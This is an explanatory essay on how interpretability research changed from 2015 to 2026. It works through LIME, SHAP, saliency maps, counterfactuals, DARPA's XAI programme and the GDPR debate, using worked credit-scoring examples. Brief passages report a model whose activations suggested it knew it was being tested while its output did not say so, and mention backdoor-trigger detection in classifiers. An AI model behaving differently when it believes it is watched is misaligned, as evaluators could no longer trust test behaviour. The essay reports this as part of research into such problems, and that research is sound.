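# How the goals of machine learning interpretability changed from 2015 to 2026

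## What is interpretability, and what did people want from it around 2015?

Interpretability is the study of how machine learning models produce their outputs, explained in terms a person can use. Engineers choose a model's general form, which has many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs match a large set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A bank can therefore have every parameter of its model on file and still be unable to say why the model refused one loan and granted another.

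Around 2015, interpretability research dealt mostly with models that classified loan applicants, patients or photographs. Users, developers and people affected by the models' decisions wanted explanations. By 2026, the best-known research teams study large language models, which write text and increasingly take actions on computers. These teams mainly look for signs that a model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

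### Why a trained network is hard to read

Take an invented lender that scores applicants on three facts and lends to anyone who reaches 550:

score = 600 + 10 × (average age of accounts in years) − 2 × (debt ratio in percent) − 40 × (late payments)

An applicant with five-year-old accounts, a debt ratio of 30 percent and two late payments gets 600 + 50 − 60 − 80 = 510, and the lender refuses. The calculation shows the reason. Each late payment subtracts 40 points from any applicant's score, and with one fewer, this applicant would have scored exactly 550. Real lenders have used similar methods. Zachary Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a close relative of this formula, and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

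The lender could instead feed the same three facts to a small deep network with two layers of 100 units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the three facts by its own three weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Each unit in the second layer does the same to the 100 numbers it receives, and a final weighted sum turns the second layer's output into a score. The network has 10,601 parameters, compared with the formula's four. The lender can print them all, but that won't help much. A weight in the second layer multiplies a number that already mixes account age, debt and late payments, so it doesn't correspond to anything a loan officer could name. And because different units output zero for different applicants, the effect of one more late payment on the score changes from person to person.

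The network's activations are the numbers its units compute for a particular applicant, 200 of them here. The network computes new activations for every input, whereas its parameters stay fixed once training ends. Much of the later research tries to read activations, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes as lists of raw numbers that are opaque to a human reader. Networks have also grown, and the largest ones researchers now examine have trillions of parameters.

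### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One solution is to build only models that are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read their structure, as with the three-variable score. The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation of it. For the small network, such a method might change each of the three facts slightly, one at a time, and measure how much the score changes. The result is a feature attribution, a measure of how much each input contributed to an output.

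Post hoc explanations necessarily leave out some of what a model computes. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation matching everything the model computed would itself be the model, making the original unnecessary. Leblanc also borrows an analogy from Rudin and her colleagues, in which an estate agent says that the roof and backyard determined a house's price but never says how. Because explanations are incomplete, they can be convincing even when they match little of what the model computed. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the model's actual computation, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a person.

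Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "interpretability". Leblanc uses it only for models that people can read directly, and uses "explainability" for methods applied afterwards. Lipton uses "interpretability" for both, as do Barez and colleagues.

Alignment and misaligned cognition are terms from the later part of this history. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for instance, describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and works to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Misaligned cognition is internal processing that serves goals the developers did not intend, such as planning to deceive. "Cognition" here means computation and does not imply consciousness. Lipton used the word "alignment" in his closing paragraph in 2016, but he meant that machine learning should fit what society wants of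 it, and he did not raise the concern that a model might have aims of its own.

### What people wanted

Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for a workshop, after reading the young literature and finding that researchers did not agree on why they wanted interpretable models. The usual measures of a model require only its predictions and the right answers, so he reasoned that anyone who has those and still asks for an interpretation must want something the measures miss. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a number to maximise. The later magazine version adds that if engineers could write such a function, they would train on it and consider the problem solved.

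He divided what people wanted from interpretability into five goals, the first of which was trust. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, an accuracy test is enough and interpretability is unnecessary. If it means feeling at ease with a model one understands, it may serve no purpose beyond the feeling. A more useful definition concerns whether people can hand over control to the model, which depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. Relying on a model adds no risk if it errs only where people also err, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs a person watching it.

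Some researchers hoped interpretability would help them find causal relationships. A model trained to predict will use any association that improves its predictions, causal or not, but examining the model might suggest causal hypotheses for scientists to test, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer. Lipton claimed only that models could suggest such hypotheses, not confirm them, because an unobserved third factor may cause both of the associated variables.

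By transferability he meant whether a model still works when conditions change. His main example came from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low. He also used the example of credit scores. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make them more able to repay. Arguably, a readable score makes this easier, so readability can conflict with transferability.

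A more modest goal is informativeness, which means giving people information they can combine with their own knowledge. A student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper learns little if the adviser only names a conference. Similarly, a diagnostic model might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

The fifth goal was fair and ethical decisions. Courts were already using software to predict who would reoffend, and accuracy figures could not show whether the predictions discriminated by race. New European rules also seemed to entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions about them and a chance to contest those decisions. Lipton argued that people can contest a decision only if the explanation makes claims that could be shown to be false, and the decision can be changed if they are.

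A year later, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly treated interpretability as a rough check on other goals, such as fairness, privacy, robustness and causality. They noted that where researchers had formally defined one of these goals, as they had for parts of fairness and privacy, they could study it rigorously without interpretability, which on this view is useful for the goals people cannot yet define.

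### What was supposed to deliver it

Lipton then listed the properties that researchers treated as interpretability. The strictest is simulatability, which for him means that a person can take the model's inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Later researchers also use the term for a person's ability to predict a model's output from an explanation alone. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to make sense by itself. A decision tree is decomposable when each branching point corresponds to a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

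Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a single solution, but at the time they had no such guarantee for deep networks.

Post hoc explanation made up the rest. Some researchers trained a second model to describe the first one's choices in words. Others drew saliency maps, which are heat maps over an image showing the pixels that most affect the output. Others retrieved the training examples that the model treated as most similar to the input. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single input.

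Having separated these properties, Lipton disputed the common view that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no more simulatable than a network, and a sufficiently deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a single weight can mislead, since the one linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or a weak immune system. And to predict as well as deep networks, linear models often need inputs so heavily processed that nobody can say what they mean. Linearity helps make the three-variable score readable, but the score also has to be small and use familiar inputs.

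### Lipton's complaint

Papers rarely connected the properties of a model to what people wanted from interpretability. They called a model interpretable without saying in which sense, or what the reader would gain. Lipton concluded that there was no agreed definition, even an unwritten one, and that these claims only sounded scientific.

He based "rarely" on his own reading of a few dozen papers and did not count how many failed to make the connection, so it is a judgement. The gap itself is easy to check with the invented lender's score. The score is simulatable and decomposable, and statisticians understand how to fit it, but none of this shows whether late payments cause default or whether the formula would still work in a recession. It also does not show that the score is fair. Leblanc points out that removing a sensitive variable such as race is not enough, because harmless-looking variables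 can together carry the same information. A readable model shows exactly how it uses those variables, but he says this clarity does not guarantee fairness.

Post hoc explanations had a worse problem, since it was unclear what would make one correct. Lipton described a project in which researchers trained a model to explain a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Because the training rewarded explanations for resembling what people say, they could be plausible without being true of the agent. He feared that developers who tuned explanations to satisfy people would, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones, and compared the danger to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often hidden discrimination. In the magazine version, he more bluntly accused the literature of having "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by just asking people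 which explanations they preferred.

He argued that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should define the term, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. He did not think a readable model was always the better choice, because a transparent model that wins doctors' confidence but predicts less well might set back patient care.

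### Three periods

The field's leading aim has changed twice since then. The dates below are approximate and mark when each aim came to the front.

- From about 2015, researchers built explanations for users and developers. LIME and SHAP, a feature attribution method from 2017, became the standard tools.
- From about 2020, a group of researchers aimed at complete reverse engineering of neural networks, under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Nelson Elhage and colleagues stated the hope in 2021, in a passage that the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes: to recover a network's computations much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.
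- From about 2025, leading teams moved to targeted safety work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced on 1 December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from complete reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress on present-day models. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift on 3 December 2026, towards research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months.

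The periods overlap a good deal. Lipton's 2016 catalogue of post hoc methods already included a project, co-authored by Christopher Olah, that altered images to activate chosen units inside a network. Olah went on to lead much of the work on reverse engineering networks, which continues today. Nanda and colleagues still call it "one bet among several", and Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that its prospects are much better than he had feared, because individual units in modern networks are more readable than researchers believed.

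The first period never ended outside the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Barez and colleagues describe SHAP, LIME and saliency methods as still widely used for explanation and debugging. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a January 2026 comparison of readable models, sorted them by simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, Lipton's categories from ten years earlier. It also capped the depth of its decision trees so that a person could follow them.

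### Four questions for comparing them

Lipton's complaint applies to any period, since a method can be judged only against a purpose. Four questions bring the purpose out:

1. Who is the explanation for?
2. What should it let them do?
3. What counts as success?
4. Could the model itself be working against the explainer?

For the refused applicant, the first three questions have fairly clear answers. The explanation is for the applicant, who wants to contest the decision or do better next time. It succeeds if it gives the real reasons for the decision and acting on them changes the outcome. A doctor, a judge and a scientist would each answer differently, which is a large part of why Lipton found the literature so muddled.

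The fourth question hardly arose in 2016, when the network was seen as complicated and the only opponents were people. Borrowers gamed their scores, and a lender might prefer a flattering explanation to an accurate one. Leblanc cites the view that in most requests for explanations, the provider and the receiver have opposing interests. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported on their examination of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's activations suggested that it believed it was being tested, but its written output did not mention a test. Examiners can therefore no longer take its behaviour in a test as a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, though these cases do not yet show the model working against them.

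## What were the first popular methods meant to do for users and developers?

The early methods were meant to help users learn when to rely on a model and help developers find out what was wrong with it. The best-known example of finding a fault in a model is the pneumonia model that Lipton cited, and its history begins about twenty years before his paper.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that neural networks made the best predictions, but the project's researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

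They worried about the misleading link between asthma and lower risk, which they had noticed in a different system that learned written rules from the same kind of records. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which had lowered their death rate. But the new model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and asthma would have made it more likely to recommend sending a patient home. An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal this danger, because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients.

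If the rule system had learned this, the neural networks almost certainly had too. The researchers knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

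Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The training procedure learns the shape of each curve, and a doctor can view them all as graphs. In this model, being under 50 contributes about −0.27 and being 86 about +0.35, which multiplies the odds of death by roughly 1.4. The model also includes ten terms that each combine two facts, such as age and cancer, which the researchers drew as heat maps.

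The dataset covered 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model gave up little accuracy here, if any.

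The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A doctor could redraw or delete it. Deleting a graph does not change the average prediction, because the model centres each graph on zero. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers again suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason, and wanted someone to investigate before anyone edited those two graphs. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

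Here interpretability was used for debugging, and it depended heavily on what the readers already knew. The graph showed that the model associated asthma with survival, but readers needed medical knowledge to explain the association or recognize it as dangerous. They also needed medical judgement to redraw the curve, since the records showed little of what happens to asthma patients without intensive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and said that a human expert would still have to understand and edit it before use.

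### LIME

Most developers already had a model they could not interpret. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) offered these developers LIME, a method that explains individual predictions from any classifier. They argued that people won't use a model they don't trust, and distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

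Suppose a model classifies a photograph as a wolf. LIME then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
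5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are visible, using no more than a fixed number of patches, such as ten.

The patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model most strongly support "wolf". For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

In symbols, let f be the original model, x the input and g a candidate explanation. LIME looks for the g that minimises

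L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, Ω is zero if g uses at most K patches or words and infinite if it uses more. The mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ lists which patches are present in z. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy z and the original x grows, and σ sets how quickly. Because no fast method finds the exact minimum, LIME first selects K patches with a standard statistical procedure and then fits their weights.

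LIME only needs to run a model, so it can treat the model as a black box. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that it has limits. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why. And if the model's behaviour changes sharply even among very similar inputs, a linear approximation may not be faithful to it.

The LIME researchers' first example was a classifier that sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94 percent of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. The researchers removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version,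 which did worse on the original test but reached 69.0 percent on the web pages. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, whereas anyone choosing by the original test scores would have picked the worse one.

In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3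 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

That is a large change, although the experiment was small. It had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, so a little of the effect may come from the second look. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment did not test whether explanations would have preserved their trust in a good one.

To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, the researchers used simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words on average. The test was sensible, but these classifiers were easier to explain than the deep networks that people most wanted to explain.

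### SHAP

LIME's rule for weighting the altered copies was reasonable, but no proof justified it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) replaced it with a rule derived from game theory. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which represent each player's fair share of what a group wins together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

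Sharing out the output is difficult only when inputs interact. Suppose the invented lender now uses a network that looks at just two facts and gives these scores:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 660 | 600 |
| High debt | 640 | 500 |

High debt lowers an applicant's score by 20 points if she has always paid on time, but by 100 if she has not. If a quarter of all applicants have each combination of debt and payment history, the average score is 600. An applicant with high debt and late payments scores 500, and the lender refuses her because it still requires 550. SHAP splits the 100-point difference between her score and the average into a part due to her debt and a part due to her late payments.

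It does so by revealing her facts one at a time. Applicants with high debt score 570 on average, so revealing her debt first lowers the expected score by 30, and revealing the late payments then lowers it by a further 70. In the opposite order, the late payments lower it from 600 to 550, and the debt takes off the remaining 50. SHAP averages the two orders:

- debt: (−30 − 50) / 2 = −40
- late payments: (−70 − 50) / 2 = −60

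With n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected score from revealing input i after the inputs in S, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which i comes right after those inputs. With two inputs, both shares are one half.

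Lundberg and Lee wanted attributions with three properties. The attributions should add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, as −40 and −60 do here. A missing input should get an attribution of zero. And if revealing an input always adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's, whichever other inputs are known, its attribution should be at least as high for the first model. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties, which gave SHAP a mathematical justification that LIME did not have.

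The theorem does not establish whether this is the explanation a person needs. The refused applicant might read −40 as the number of points she would gain by paying off her debt, but SHAP compares her with the average applicant rather than showing what she should do next. Moving her to low debt would raise her score by 100 points to 600, and removing the late payments would raise it to 640. Either change would get her the loan.

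Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible sets doubles with every input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's main approximation, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with new weights. It tests the model on a sample of input combinations and fits a linear model, giving the most weight to combinations that include nearly all the inputs or almost none. To fill in the missing inputs, it usually assumes that inputs are independent, though debt and late payments are probably related.

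In the SHAP user study, online workers read descriptions of very simple models and divided the credit for each output among the inputs. In one model, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 with both. The workers' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. This shows that SHAP fits people's sense of fair credit when they can understand the whole model, but the study did not test whether they would interpret SHAP values correctly for a model they do not understand.

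### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are older than both methods. They are computed from a network's internals, using the same kind of calculation that trains it. Training repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network that classified photographs by giving each of 1,000 classes a score. They kept the weights fixed and calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a class such as "dog".

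The answer is the gradient, which has one number for each pixel and colour. Suppose that raising a pixel's red value by one unit changes the dog score by +0.02, and that the figures for green and blue are −0.05 and +0.01. The method ignores the signs and keeps the largest number, so this pixel gets 0.05. In symbols, the saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is

M(i, j) = max over colours c of | ∂S / ∂I(i, j, c) |

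where S is the class score and I is the image. Drawn as brightness, these values make the heat map. One backward pass through the network produces all of them, which made saliency maps much cheaper than LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the bright pixels lay on the object by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. The method failed on 46.4 percent of images, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which was respectable for a network trained only on class labels. But locating the dog does not explain the network's score. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and because the map leaves out the gradient's sign, it cannot show whether a region counted for "dog" or against it. Later researchers found more serious failures in some attribution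 methods, including maps that hardly depended on what the network had learned.

### What DARPA asked for

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, started from users' needs. It planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the programme's software toolkit, XAITK. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions. Their examples were an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a route.

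After reading an explanation, the user was supposed to know why the system had acted as it did, why it had not done something else, when it would succeed or fail, when to trust it and, if possible, how to correct it. DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. By that standard, an explanation also succeeds if it lowers trust in an unreliable system, as LIME's did with the husky classifier.

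Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks, others built more readable models, and others worked on black-box methods like LIME. Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that the real measure was how much explanations helped people. The evaluation plan was therefore more demanding than in most early papers. It would test users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Each team would test its system with full, partial and no explanations, and compare it with a leading system that could not produce explanations.

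In July 2021, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The studies had involved about 12,700 people, including about 1,900 supervised by a researcher. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the system was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

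These conclusions are more qualified than the programme's original hopes, and the summary gives no effect sizes. The preference for explanations is also weak evidence that they work, since people may like an explanation that does not help them. One project with radiologists shows why the measures need to stay separate. A system looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its answers with similar examples. The radiologists became better at predicting the system's answers (simulatability) than at identifying the condition.

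Another project dealt with backdoors, which an attacker can add during training so that a classifier makes mistakes whenever a chosen trigger appears in an image. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that let people look for likely triggers and test them, and Turek reported that people using it did better than the automated detectors of September 2020. A model with a backdoor could mislead the person examining it, but only because a human attacker had set it up that way.

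### Who used the explanations

While DARPA's teams were testing explanations on users, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examined how companies and other organisations used explanations. The researchers interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and most of these data scientists wanted help finding out why a model performed badly.

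The other thirty or so spoke about methods already in use or under study. Feature attribution was the most common, usually with Shapley values. Its main users were the engineers who had built the model and wanted to check it before release. Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues listed in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people the decisions affected. The organisations were not a random sample, as most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Its members were probably more interested than most organisations in explaining themselves to the public.

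The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations inside their companies. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some could leak information about the training data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the method was slow and kept returning the same few highly unusual drivers. Explanations could also reveal that a model used coincidental patterns, which helped engineers but was awkward to show customers. One company found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling.

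Many organisations treated an expert's judgement as the correct answer and checked explanations against it. Doctors would catch the asthma error this way. But an expert can also accept an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model, or mistake a true but unexpected finding for an error. One company that explained credit models found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition, which could have been due to a problem with either LIME or the model.

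*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) described a follow-up workshop that brought in lawyers and policymakers because so little work had involved people outside the organisations. Three years later, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) still described explainable AI in practice as aimed at developers.

By 2019, the same credit company was showing explanations to its staff but not yet to borrowers. Risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before a model went into use, loan officers could see them for individual decisions, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions. The company hoped to show them to borrowers eventually.

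## What did law and the fairness debate ask of explanations?

Lawyers and fairness researchers wanted the people affected by automated decisions to receive explanations. If a bank refuses someone a loan, or software scores a defendant as likely to commit another crime, that person should be able to learn why and to object. The explanation has to give the real reasons in terms that someone with no technical training can understand. The organisation that made the decision usually provides the explanation, and it may not want the person to object.

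### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

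Both sides could be right, as an invented example with 100 defendants in each of two groups shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, reoffended | 45 | 15 |
| High-risk label, did not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 5 | 15 |
| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 20 | 60 |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people labeled high-risk reoffend, so the label means the same thing in each. But the tool gives that label to 30 of the 50 people in group A who never reoffend (60 percent), and to 10 of the 70 in group B (14 percent). When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose label means the same thing in both must make at least one kind of mistake more often in one group.

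An explanation could still help an individual defendant by showing which facts raised her score, so that she could correct a mistake in her record or argue that some fact should not count. It could not settle which of the two standards of fairness a court should adopt. It would not reveal the conflict between them either, because the difference in error rates appears only in the outcomes of many people. COMPAS also did not take race as an input, so an attribution over its inputs would have had no entry for race.

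In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubted that explaining individual decisions helps much in enforcing fairness, and thought large-scale statistics were better for finding systematic bias. They cited an experiment in which models built mainly on inputs that people considered fair were slightly more racist and less accurate. Leblanc likewise notes that researchers mostly use statistics to demonstrate fairness.

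### Did European law contain a right to explanation?

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Within months of its adoption, Goodman and Flaxman told machine learning researchers in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could ask whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant was from a minority. Companies had reason to pay attention because fines could reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater.

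Goodman and Flaxman also thought explanations would help with discrimination, because the law could not prevent it simply by banning inputs. Banning race still allows stand-ins such as postcodes, and banning everything correlated with race could leave a model with almost nothing useful. They simulated a lender that approved applicants only if the lower end of the range for their estimated chance of repaying was above 90 percent. Every applicant's true chance was 95 percent. In datasets of 500 people, the lender still refused all non-white applicants whenever they made up less than about 30 percent of the population, because it had too few examples to be confident about them. A list of an applicant's own facts would not reveal this cause, which lies in the dataset.

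The legal claim soon met resistance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that Goodman and Flaxman had run together binding and non-binding parts of the GDPR. The dispute turned on three passages:

- Article 22 covers decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits them under a contract or with consent, people can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It does not mention an explanation.
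- Recital 71, in the preamble, does mention a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals guide the reading of a law and do not bind anyone.
- Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read the last passage as a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. The invented lender could satisfy it by telling all applicants that it considers account age, debt and late payments, without telling the refused applicant that her two late payments had lowered her score by 80 points. An earlier draft of the GDPR had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, and they inferred that legislators had left it out on purpose.

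Other lawyers were less certain. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called the provisions a "strange mishmash" that did not firmly establish a right to explanation and that member states might interpret differently. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) accepted that no single provision created the right, but argued from Articles 13 to 15 that the right existed.

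### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Wachter and Mittelstadt still wanted people to receive explanations, whatever the law required. With Russell, they proposed counterfactual explanations, which a company could give without revealing how its model works. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the facts that would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant because her income is £30,000, but would have offered her the loan at £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

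To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that gets the desired result and differs as little as possible from the real record x:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second measures how much the record has changed. The search repeats with a larger and larger λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggested this measure of distance:

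d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far people typically are from the median on fact k. Dividing by it puts years, percentages and counts on a common scale. The measure also favours changing a few facts over changing many slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

The refused applicant has five-year-old accounts, a debt ratio of 30 percent and two late payments. Her score under the original three-fact formula is 510, and she needs 550. Suppose the median absolute deviations are 2.5 years, 10 percentage points and one late payment. Three single changes would each bring her to exactly 550:

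- one late payment instead of two, at a distance of 1 / 1 = 1
- accounts averaging nine years instead of five, at a distance of 4 / 2.5 = 1.6
- a debt ratio of 10 percent instead of 30, at a distance of 20 / 10 = 2

If λ is 0.0001, the penalty for leaving her record unchanged is 0.0001 × 40² = 0.16, which is less than the penalty for removing a late payment. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for leaving it unchanged is 16, so the search removes the late payment. The lender can then tell her that she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of two.

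That explanation is correct, and she could use it to contest the decision if one of the late payments was the bank's mistake. If both are real, she can't undo them. Recourse means a change the person can make, and here that is more likely to be paying off debt, which the formula ranked last. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and noted that the closest one may not be the most helpful.

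Even a change that looks practical can fail, because the method assumes that changing one fact leaves the others the same. Suppose the applicant reduces her debt ratio to 10 percent by paying off and closing her oldest account, which lowers the average age of her remaining accounts to three years. Her new score is 600 + 30 − 20 − 80 = 530, and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored such connections. They thought companies would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public, and that counterfactuals were useful without one. The advice also holds only while the lender keeps the same model.

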